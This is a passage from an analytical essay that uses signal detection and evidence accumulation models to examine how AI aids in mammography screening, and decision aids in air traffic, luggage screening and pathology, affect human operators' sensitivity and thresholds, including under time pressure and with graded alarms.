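
The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among examinations that the AI considered normal, radiologists in the AI group found 13 cancers per 100,000, while those in the control group, who did not use the AI software, found 23. This is weak evidence because the comparison includes only 45 cancers and does not adjust for the choice of software. If the difference is real, radiologists missed about 0.06 cancers per 1,000 women screened because of the tag, far fewer than the additional cancers they found because of the safety net.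 They also read tagged examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds instead of 30.

More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, and follow-up on interval cancers is needed to determine how much the women benefited.

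### Adding or replacing a reader

Some programmes hide the AI's results until the radiologists have read the mammogram, so the AI cannot affect that reading. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study), two radiologists read every mammogram as usual while the AI assessed it separately. If only the AI flagged a woman for recall, the radiologists reviewed her case again. These 1,345 reviews led to 55 more recalls. Most of the reviews took under 30 seconds.

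This arrangement can only add recalls, so it cannot lose a cancer the radiologists had already found or remove one of their false alarms. Whether the team moves to a higher ROC curve depends on how many of the added recalls are cancers. The reviewers rejected 96 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so they, rather than the AI, largely set the threshold for the extra recalls.

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist and AI together found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. Both improvements are small, and they could have occurred without any radiologist detecting more than before.

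Replacement makes sense if the AI is at least as good as the reader it replaces. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone had a hit rate of 54.1 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5.7 per cent, against 43.7 and 4.8 per cent for the first human reader. These figures correspond to a d′ of 1.68 for the AI and 1.51 for the reader, so the AI was both a little more sensitive and a little more liberal. (The hit rates are lower than MASAI's partly because a longer follow-up counts more late cancers as misses.)

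When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones. An AI's criterion can therefore shift after installation even if nobody changes a setting. If a hospital's recalls then rose, it might blame its radiologists for a change that came from the software.

### Do the radiologists themselves detect more?

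To test whether AI helps an individual reader, researchers have to compare the same people with and without it, and leave out any sorting or second reading. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study that did this. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their attention on the suspicious areas. The researchers compared ROC curves, so a change of threshold alone cannot explain the result.

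This is a gain for one reader with one aid, and it is closer to evidence of better perception than anything in MASAI or PRAIM. It does not establish that perception improved, because sensible use of the AI's scores would also have moved the radiologists to a higher ROC curve. The change in where they looked suggests that they may have both perceived more and made use of the scores.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, radiologist Filippo Pesapane mentions another July 2026 study, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. He contrasts it with an experiment from the same month in which AI made readers miss cancers, and concludes that the human reader accounts for the difference. A simpler explanation is that the second experiment counted the cases in which the AI was wrong.

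### When the AI is wrong

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

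The experienced readers' median hit rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent on the cancers that the AI missed. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 79 to 61 per cent, on the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked.

Simply copying the AI's marks would have increased false alarms, so their fall needs another explanation. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall patients overall in the second round. The low scores on many marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which the AI marked a healthy breast with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked the case for recall on their own, but only two did so with the AI. Readers may treat a low-scoring mark more as weak evidence that the breast is healthy than as an alarm.

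The reading with AI always came second, and no one read the cases twice without AI, so practice could also have contributed to the difference between readings. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers list two limitations, the small number of correctly cleared cases and the readers' lack of experience with AI. The AI correctly cleared only six cases, too few for a reliable estimate of the readers' criterion when it flagged nothing.

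Taib and colleagues argue that the readers searched less thoroughly, because they made fewer eye fixations on the cancers that the AI had missed. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which seems too small a change to explain the loss of almost half their hits. The readers may have looked at the right place and decided that it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, which would mean that they applied a stricter threshold when the AI gave no mark.

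As Dunn's example showed, readers who apply a stricter threshold when the AI flags nothing are not necessarily making a mistake. It depends on whether the gain on flagged cases outweighs the loss on the rest. If an AI flags 87 per cent of cancers and readers' hit rate drops by 32 points on the other 13 per cent, that loss lowers the overall hit rate by about 4 points. A gain of 5 points on the flagged cancers would raise it by slightly more than that.

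In the experiment, though, the AI flagged healthy cases slightly more often than cancers, so its d′ was just below zero and readers would have done best to ignore it. They could not know that, and their behaviour might have suited an AI with a normal error rate. The fall to 39 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many cancers AI-assisted screening misses, but it suggests how much would go wrong if an AI got worse and nobody noticed.

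The researchers recommend that vendors choose a threshold that minimises missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. This agrees with the earlier calculation for Dunn, whose team did better when the aid was more liberal. But readers took longer over cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for a case with none and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system affect radiologists at every level of experience. Their 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is, and were given a suggested category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

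| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The experiment measures how far radiologists follow advice, but it leaves d′ and c unknown. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how often the same radiologists would have been right alone. The large gap between the columns is therefore not a measure of the harm the AI did. If the radiologists would have rated 65 per cent of images correctly on their own, the right suggestions helped them on 28 images and the wrong ones hurt them on 12. The scale also has several categories, and a wrong category does not always mean a wrong decision about recall.

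It does show that the direction of the error mattered. When the wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the others did, which in a screening programme would mean extra false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found the same pattern when nine readers checked brain scans for bulges in the arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy scan, the share that inexperienced readers rated as completely unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones.

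Experience seems to protect people against an AI's false alarms better than against its misses. An expert can look at the place a false alarm marks and recognise a normal blood vessel or a harmless lump, but when the AI misses something, there is no mark to check.

People may also find a machine's mistakes easier to overrule than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a human gave the first opinion, and a second reader then gave theirs. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Overall, decisions were less accurate with the AI first (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because its threshold was set to produce more false alarms. The AI's mistakes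 may have been more obvious than the human ones, so the higher odds of correcting them don't prove that readers distrusted the AI.

### Rare cancers and the order of decisions

Both Taib's and Dratsch's experiments used far more abnormal cases than a screening programme sees. Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston has tested whether this matters, in a series that includes the registered study NCT05272189. In that study, described in Mass General Brigham's registration text, *Project 3 Example*, twelve people judge whether patterns of coloured shapes are "bad" or "not bad", as a stand-in for deciding whether to recall a woman. They work alone in half of the blocks. In the others, a simulated AI acts as a *second reader*. The person decides first, is alerted only if the AI's answer differs, and can then keep or change the first answer.

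The AI has a d′ of 2.2 and a slightly conservative criterion of 0.5. The share of bad patterns is 10, 33, 67 or 90 per cent, and each person judges 200 patterns in every condition, with feedback. The study can therefore measure d′ and c at each base rate and test whether the distributions for good and bad patterns are equally wide. Wolfe's team predicted that as bad patterns became rarer, people would become more conservative and the AI would help less. Syfrah, a website that follows clinical trials, lists the study as complete, with results on the registry since 20 January 2026.

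The registration describes two earlier experiments in the series that had given the team good reason for the second prediction. People did better with the second reader than alone when half the patterns were bad, but significantly worse when only 10 per cent were bad.

The difference probably arises from how often the AI's objections are right. If a person has a d′ of 2, uses the best threshold for each base rate and makes errors independent of the AI's, the AI's objections to their "not bad" answers are right 71 per cent of the time when half the patterns are bad, but only 45 per cent of the time when 10 per cent are bad. At the lower base rate, a person who had learned to accept most objections would be wrong more than half the time they accepted one of these. The participants could always keep their first answer, so they must have done worse than alone because they gave the objections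 too much weight, or took less care over the first answer because they expected a correction.

PRAIM's safety net works by nearly the same rule, in a setting where cancers are far rarer than 10 per cent, and it seems to have helped. Only about 9 per cent of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, but a 9 per cent chance is well worth a second look because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. By the laboratory's standard, which treats all errors as equally bad, radiologists should have rejected nearly all the alerts. They also did not have to make a final decision on the spot, because accepting an alert only sent the case to their colleagues for discussion, and the colleagues turned down about half of those cases.

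The order of decisions may also matter. With the safety net, radiologists make their decision before seeing the AI's assessment, whereas MASAI's readers had the AI's scores and marks to help them. Kunar (*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 2022) found that people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer rare cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms.

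## Does time pressure make operators follow the aid more?

Many operators have little time to judge an image before seeing the aid's recommendation. Checkpoint screeners work while passengers queue, and air traffic controllers must decide whether two aircraft will pass too close while the aircraft fly towards each other. Hurried operators might follow the aid's recommendation to save time.

Time pressure could make operators follow the aid more. It could also leave them with less evidence, which lowers their d′, or change how readily they raise an alarm whatever the aid advises. These effects are hard to tell apart, because operators who have seen less evidence have good reason to give the aid's advice more weight.

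### How evidence builds up

Signal detection theory leaves out the time it takes to gather evidence, but *evidence accumulation models* include it. As Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, these models assume that a person takes in evidence until there is enough for one answer, then gives that answer. In one common version, each possible answer has its own running total, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a set level first. Researchers fit the models to response times as well as answers, so they can distinguish someone who settled for little evidence from someone who took it in slowly.

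Modellers call the set level a threshold, but it is different from an alarm threshold. Raising it for both answers makes a person slower and more accurate without favouring "signal" or "noise", so *stopping level* is a clearer name. A person can also have a *head start* towards one answer, for example because aircraft are common tonight, and this is the closer equivalent of the criterion c. Lowering the stopping level mainly lowers d′, even if the person's eyesight and attention are unchanged.

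Suppose Dunn watches a mark over many sweeps of the radar, on a night when half the marks are aircraft. With plenty of time, Dunn waits until the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of one answer. In a hurry, Dunn stops at 4 to 1. An aid that is right 75 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of Dunn's, gives its verdict first and so puts the odds at 3 to 1 before Dunn has looked. If evidence arrives in small steps, then

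chance of a correct answer = (S − 1/o) / (S − 1/S)

where S is the odds at which Dunn stops and o is the starting odds in favour of the correct answer. Without the aid o is 1. With correct advice it is 3, and with wrong advice it is 1/3.

| | Unhurried (stops at 19 to 1) | Hurried (stops at 4 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the aid | 95% | 80% |
| Correct when the advice is right | 99% | 98% |
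| Correct when the advice is wrong | 84% | 27% |
| Correct with the aid, all marks | 95% | 80% |
| Looking time saved by the advice | 21% | 66% |

Dunn trusts the aid equally in both columns, but overrules most of its mistakes when unhurried and few when hurried. The aid gives Dunn the same head start in both cases, but the stopping level is lower when Dunn is hurried, so the head start covers much more of the distance to it. If the aid were right more than 80 per cent of the time, hurried Dunn would reach that level without looking at the mark. So people who follow wrong advice more often under time pressure do not necessarily trust the aid more.

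The advice also makes Dunn faster but no more accurate overall, because Dunn still decides once the odds reach the same level. To make fewer errors, Dunn would have to use the saved time to keep looking.

Experiments support the distinction between the two settings. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to pick out blast cells, which are associated with acute leukaemia, from images of white blood cells. Both groups lowered their stopping level when the researchers cut the time limit from five seconds to one. In separate blocks, a red dot sometimes appeared as a warning that the next image was probably a blast cell, and was right 65 per cent of the time. The dot biased both groups towards that answer. The researchers tested the dot and the one-second limit separately, so their results do not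 show whether hurried people give such a cue more weight.

People lowered their stopping level in every study of time pressure that Boag and colleagues review, whether they faced a tighter deadline, more items per minute or an instruction to be quick. Some also changed their criterion. Hurried people judging whether aircraft would pass too close became more inclined to answer "conflict", which prevents misses but causes more false alarms. In a ship-classification task, people under pressure tried harder and took in evidence faster, but the evidence was poorer, so the extra effort made up for only part of the lost time.

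### What advice does to an air traffic decision

Advice does not necessarily give the recommended answer a head start. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) used an accumulation model to examine how advice affects people's decisions. Their 24 participants, students and members of the public, each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft at the same altitude would come within five nautical miles of each other, with eight seconds for each pair. On half the trials they had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time.

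| | Correct | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 |
| Same kind of trial, no aid | 89% | 2.03 |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 |
| Same kind of trial, no aid | 89% | 2.02 |

Participants with the aid were correct about 92 per cent of the time, averaged over right and wrong advice. That was slightly more often than either the participants or the aid alone.

In the model, evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up in separate running totals. Advice mainly slowed the total for the answer the aid did not recommend, so when the aid advised "conflict", evidence for "no conflict" built up more slowly. Evidence for the recommended answer built up only slightly faster, and the level a total had to reach to trigger a response barely changed. The data did not support a version of the model in which advice gave the recommended answer a head start.

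Slowing down the rival answer is safer in one way, because it cannot trigger a decision by itself and the person still has to look at the aircraft. But it also slows correct disagreement (2.48 seconds in the table), and Strickland and colleagues warn that this could be harmful under high time pressure. They did not test this. Their participants typically used about two of their eight seconds, so a slow answer seldom came too late.

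The participants also had an unusually strong reason to think for themselves, because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice. A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (2023), compared an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time with one that was right 95 per cent of the time. People used the less accurate aid mostly as an adviser. With the more accurate aid, they counted the advice directly as evidence for the recommended answer, and those who trusted the aid more gave its advice more weight.

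Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) write in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that people generally start to use advice in this direct way once the aid is more reliable than they are. Time pressure makes people less reliable but usually doesn't affect the aid. An aid that was as reliable as Dunn on a quiet night could therefore be more reliable than Dunn during a raid, and Dunn might begin to act on its advice alone.

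People may also take longer over advice when they believe it comes from a machine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), participants checked X-rays for broken bones with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a person. They were slower and set a higher stopping level when they were told the advice came from an algorithm. A tight deadline would leave less time for that extra caution.

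### Hurried searches of luggage

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, varied time pressure in two experiments. People searched X-ray images of luggage without an aid, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. Everyone had 4.5 seconds per image on some trials and 9 seconds on others.

In the first experiment, people with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the image, and time pressure worsened performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the advice after their own inspection but before their final decision, and time pressure worsened performance only for people working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

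Whether the advice comes before or after the search may explain the difference. People who have already inspected a bag know how unsure they are and can use the advice to settle doubtful cases. People who get the advice first still have to search in a hurry, with that advice already in mind. But finding a detectable loss in one experiment and not in another is weaker evidence than a single experiment that tested both orders would provide.

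Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each X-ray people uncovered as they searched it. Their 45 novices saw each image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey, then moved a small window over it with the mouse to look for a gun or knife. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. In half of the trials, an aid gave its verdict first, without showing a location. In every 60 bags, half of them dangerous, the aid missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms, so it was right 85 per cent of the time.

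| Average with and without the aid | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity (dₐ) | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Share of the image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

The hurried group searched faster but uncovered less of the harmless bags before clearing them. Their sensitivity was much lower, and they were also more conservative, meaning less willing to report a weapon. The change in criterion may partly be an artifact, because the experiment counted running out of time as an answer of "no weapon". Unfinished searches would therefore make people look more conservative even if they required no more evidence to report a weapon. The loss of sensitivity is better supported, because unfinished searches alone would have reduced false alarms, but the hurried group's false alarm rate was about four percentage points higher.

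This rule may also explain why time pressure made luggage screeners more conservative and people judging aircraft conflicts more liberal. The luggage task counted every late answer as a cleared bag, while people watching aircraft tend to treat "conflict" as the safe answer when unsure.

With the aid, people were more willing to report a threat, as one would expect from its many false alarms, and they searched less of the harmless bags. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. None of these effects was larger under time pressure, so hurried people showed no sign of depending on the aid more.

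Rieger and colleagues think it was sensible not to lean on the aid, because people were right slightly more often alone than with it. That argument fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, below the 2.81 of people with ten seconds but well above the 1.96 of people with five. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, a hurried person who made the best use of the aid could have reached about 3.0 if the person's errors were independent of the aid's. The hurried group therefore probably had a good reason to lean on the aid, but did not.

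The hurried group did, however, rely more on where weapons usually appeared. Seventy per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and the hurried group found weapons there about five percentage points more often than elsewhere. The unhurried group found them equally often in both places. Time pressure can therefore make people rely more on an expected location without changing how much they use an aid, perhaps because knowing where to start saves time in a search, while a general warning does not.

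A dissertation by Liechty (2019), *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared these two kinds of help. Sixty people looked for a knife in images shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. They worked without an aid, with an aid that marked a place in the image, and with an aid that recommended stopping or passing the bag. Liechty plotted sensitivity (d′) against viewing time, which gave a curve that rose steeply and then levelled off. Both aids improved sensitivity when they were right 90 per cent of the time, and the one that marked a place improved it more. Neither made the curve rise faster. The marked place raised the level at which the curve flattened out, so people needed time to get the full benefit. Aids that were right 60 per cent of the time gave no benefit.

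### Evidence that haste increases dependence

In studies from 2008 onwards, Rice and colleagues found that people under extreme time pressure complied with an aid more and relied on it more. According to Rieger and colleagues, these studies also showed that a highly reliable aid could offset the harm done by time pressure. If the aid is better than the person, following it more closely brings the team's performance nearer to the aid's, so time pressure could even raise the team's accuracy. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their own result was different because Rice's time limits were much stricter and may have left people little choice but to follow the aid.

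Two later experiments, reported in Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024), came closer to Rice's findings. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, again by uncovering it with the mouse. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people working alone, but not that of people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less under time pressure and less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed its recommendations without checking thoroughly. With or without time pressure, people with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, so they were still overruling it too often.

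Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that an aid helped people most when they were most hurried. Their 129 participants saw two photographs for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. After answering, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the verdict improved their accuracy at every time limit, especially the stricter ones, but on average they remained less accurate than the system.

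A larger benefit does not by itself show greater dependence. If people adopt the system's verdict in a fixed share of disagreements, whichever side is right, then

gain in accuracy = share of disagreements in which people switch × (system's accuracy − their own accuracy)

Suppose participants are right 80 per cent of the time after looking at the photographs for ten seconds and 70 per cent after two, and switch to the system's answer in half of all disagreements, however long they look. The system then raises their accuracy by 6 percentage points after ten seconds and by 11 after two. The benefit nearly doubles because hurried participants make more mistakes for the system to correct, although they are no more likely to switch when they disagree with it.

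The share of switches is therefore better evidence of dependence than the gain in accuracy, and the most interesting part of that evidence is how people responded to wrong advice. The experiment provides little evidence about how any one person responded, because the system made only two mistakes at each time limit. At all three limits, accuracy fell when the system was wrong. Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier version with easier photographs, and its results were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

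Time pressure can also affect how people decide more than it affects the evidence available to them. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. All the information needed for the right answer stayed on the screen, and following the AI saved people the effort of working it out. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

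*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, found that under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were faster than the other groups and accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. These differences did not appear without time pressure. The hurried groups were similarly accurate whichever kind of help they had. Giving the advice first therefore saved time with little loss of accuracy, because the time people saved on correct advice roughly made up for the mistakes they let through.

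In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off every five minutes. After working under pressure, people kept behaving in much the same way when it stopped. Testing the same people with and without a strict time limit can therefore underestimate the limit's effect. This may have affected Rieger and Manzey's first baggage experiments, in which everyone worked at both speeds.

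Time pressure can also make people follow advice less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes research in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's. That makes sense when people have already chosen an answer, because reconsidering it takes time. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people received advice after giving a first answer. Time pressure raised or lowered their reliance on that advice, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

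### Pathologists who estimate a percentage

Most of these participants were novices. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a routine task, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside each one. Half of the judgements in each round had a time limit.

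The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm done by time pressure. In about 7 per cent of cases, though, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. This rate did not rise under time pressure, but the errors were larger.

The 7 per cent is a rough measure of automation bias. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI, so it amounts to about 40 cases at most, or around 20 with the timer and 20 without. With so few cases, a moderate increase with the timer could easily have gone unnoticed. The figure probably also includes some changes that the AI did not cause, because experts who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, will not always give the same answer, and nobody in the experiment made the second estimate without the AI.

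The experts were giving a number, so the study has no hits, false alarms or yes-or-no criterion. It measures how far people moved towards the advice. A common measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical version of this idea to all the estimates. The AI's figure had more influence with the timer than without it, but the expert's own first estimate counted slightly more in both conditions. If the weight rose from 0.44 to 0.49, for example, an AI figure 20 percentage points higher would raise the experts' answers by about 9 points without the timer and 10 with it.

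Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight as *anchoring*, a tendency to stay too close to a figure one has seen. But some weight on good advice is correct. If the experts' errors and the AI's are independent, the best weight is

V(expert) / [V(expert) + V(AI)]

where V is the average squared error of each. It is 0.5 when both are equally accurate, and it rises when haste makes the expert less accurate. In the example, if 0.44 was right without the timer, 0.49 would be right with it as long as the typical size of an expert's own error grew by about 11 per cent. The real increase may likewise have been a reasonable response to worse evidence. The larger errors do not settle the matter, because anyone who gives more weight to an adviser will be further out when the adviser is wrong and closer when the adviser is right.

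In an earlier analysis of the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked at cases in which the AI repeated an expert's own mistake. The experts followed the AI more closely when it agreed with their earlier wrong judgement. Time pressure weakened this link, although it increased their use of the advice overall. Hurried experts seem to have relied more on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

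### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Time pressure did not harm the performance of people with an aid in the medical search task, but it made people accept more wrong advice in the puzzles. Following the aid more closely could cause both results, because people who rely more on a good aid are harmed less by time pressure but also accept more of the aid's mistakes.

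The strictness of the limit probably explains much of the rest. In the 2021 luggage study, people with five seconds gave their correct answers after 3.2 seconds on average, so on many bags the limit did not force them to change how they worked. Two seconds is a severe limit for comparing faces, since people under no pressure take five or six. Rice's limits were also severe. A mild limit mainly makes people search faster, while a severe one leaves them with little evidence besides the advice.

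The aid's accuracy relative to the person's also matters. People who were right 88 per cent of the time had little to gain from copying an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time. In the face and medical tasks, the aids that reduced the harm from time pressure were more accurate than the people using them. Relative accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Rieger and Manzey's first baggage experiment also included a highly reliable aid, and the people who had it still did worse under time pressure.

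The order of advice could explain that experiment's result, but it does not explain every result. In the medical search task, the advice must have come before people finished searching, because they searched less with the aid, yet time pressure did them no harm. In the puzzles, hurried people followed advice too much when it came first. The missing factor may be what people can do with the time they save. An AI can give someone the solution to a puzzle, but a person who gets a general warning about a bag still has to find the weapon or trust the warning. No experiment has varied the order of advice, the strictness of the time limit, the quality of the aid and the task together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

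### When following the aid more is right

An operator who loses sensitivity should shift the criterion further in response to the aid's verdicts. If time pressure halves d′, the best shift doubles, even though the aid is no more accurate than before. The table applies this to a night when half the marks are aircraft. Dunn's aid has a neutral threshold and is right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of Dunn's.

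| Dunn's d′ | Shift after each verdict | Correct overall | Aid's mistakes that Dunn overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (unhurried) | 1.10 (best) | 93% | 46% |
| 1 (hurried) | 1.10 (unchanged) | 88% | 27% |
| 1 (hurried) | 2.20 (best) | 90% | 4% |

If Dunn doesn't adjust when hurried, the team does worse than the aid alone. If Dunn makes the best shift in threshold, the team does very slightly better than the aid, but Dunn catches almost none of the aid's mistakes. A researcher who looked only at the cases the aid got wrong would diagnose severe automation bias, even though Dunn was making the best possible use of the aid. Someone who employs Dunn specifically to catch the aid's mistakes should provide more time, because no way of weighing the advice will let Dunn do that job well under these conditions.

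The argument depends on the aid staying accurate. A storm that fills the screen with marks hurries the operator and may also make the aid less accurate, in which case its usual record is a poor guide. The argument also depends on how accurate the aid normally is. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, Dunn should still shift the criterion twice as far when hurried as when unhurried, but should not copy every verdict.

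Time pressure also does not require operators to trust the aid's alarms and its silence equally. If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, a hurried screener can quickly decide to send every flagged bag for a search and use the time saved to inspect the bags that the aid did not flag. This increases compliance with the aid's alarms without increasing reliance on its silence.

Sometimes the aid itself creates the time pressure. Trueblood and colleagues point out that American regulators let technicians screening for cervical cancer examine up to 200 slides a day, instead of 100, if they use an automated imaging system. In one study of technicians using such a system, the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent. Without the false alarm rate, we cannot tell how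 much of this change came from poorer detection and how much from a higher threshold for reporting a slide as abnormal, but the system did not make up for the lost time.

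## Which ways of giving advice raise sensitivity?

Giving operators more time per case slows the work, so designers usually try to change the advice instead. They can show how confident the aid is, show its verdict only on request, disclose its error rates, withhold its verdict until the operator has judged the case alone, or move the aid's own threshold. Any of these changes improves detection only if it raises team d′.

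### Graded alarms

A *graded alarm*, also called a likelihood alarm, adds levels such as "warning" between "danger" and "safe". This keeps some of the information that a yes-or-no alarm discards, and the operator can use a different threshold for each level.

Suppose half the marks are aircraft, Dunn has a d′ of 1.5, and the aid has a d′ of 2 and makes independent errors. The aid could divide the marks like this:

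| Aid's message | Share of aircraft | Share of strays | Dunn's best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 50% | 2% | −2.06 |
| Warning | 34% | 14% | −0.61 |
| Possibly safe | 14% | 34% | 0.61 |
| Safe | 2% | 50% | 2.06 |

Going from two levels to four raises the best possible team d′ from 2.27 to 2.43, close to the 2.50 that Dunn could reach by seeing the aid's full evidence. The share of marks judged correctly rises from 87 to 89 per cent. A small experiment could easily miss a gain of that size, and a little confusion about the extra levels could cancel it.

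Robert Sorkin and two colleagues proposed graded alarms in 1988. In their experiment, which had only four participants, the extra levels helped only under a heavy workload. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) also found the clearest benefit under a heavy workload. It concluded that people with graded alarms may respond to fewer alarms overall, but that more of their responses are to true ones.

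*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels. The 44 students in the study ran the simulated chemical plant described earlier and could not check the containers, 30 per cent of which were bad. All three alarms had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged the same 68 containers in every 100, differing only in how finely they divided those 68.

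| Alarm | Flagged containers that students repaired | Bad ones repaired (of 30) | Good ones repaired (of 70) | Team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 alarms | 16 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 17 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 strong warnings, 1 of 34 weak warnings | 20 | 9 | 1.6 |

The last three columns are estimates, which assume that students could not tell true from false alerts of the same level because they had no other information. The measured results agree with these estimates. Students made significantly fewer errors with each added level, mainly because they repaired fewer good containers. The number of misses did not differ significantly.

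By this estimate, the grades more than doubled team sensitivity but never raised it above the alarm's own 1.7. Most of the two-level alarm's alerts were false, and students obeyed a more or less random half of them, which wasted much of the alarm's information. With the graded alarm, students could use the grades to decide which alerts to obey.

A stricter two-level alarm might have done the same. As Wiczorek and colleagues point out, students with four levels treated the weak warnings almost like a green light, so in effect they had a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. An alarm that sounded only for the top two levels would have flagged 34 containers, 23 of them bad. A student who obeyed it every time would have made 18 errors per 100 containers, about as many as the students with four levels made. A later experiment in the same simulated plant supports this explanation. Team sensitivity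 was higher with either four levels or a strict two-level alarm than with a liberal two-level alarm, and the strict alarm led to the fewest misses.

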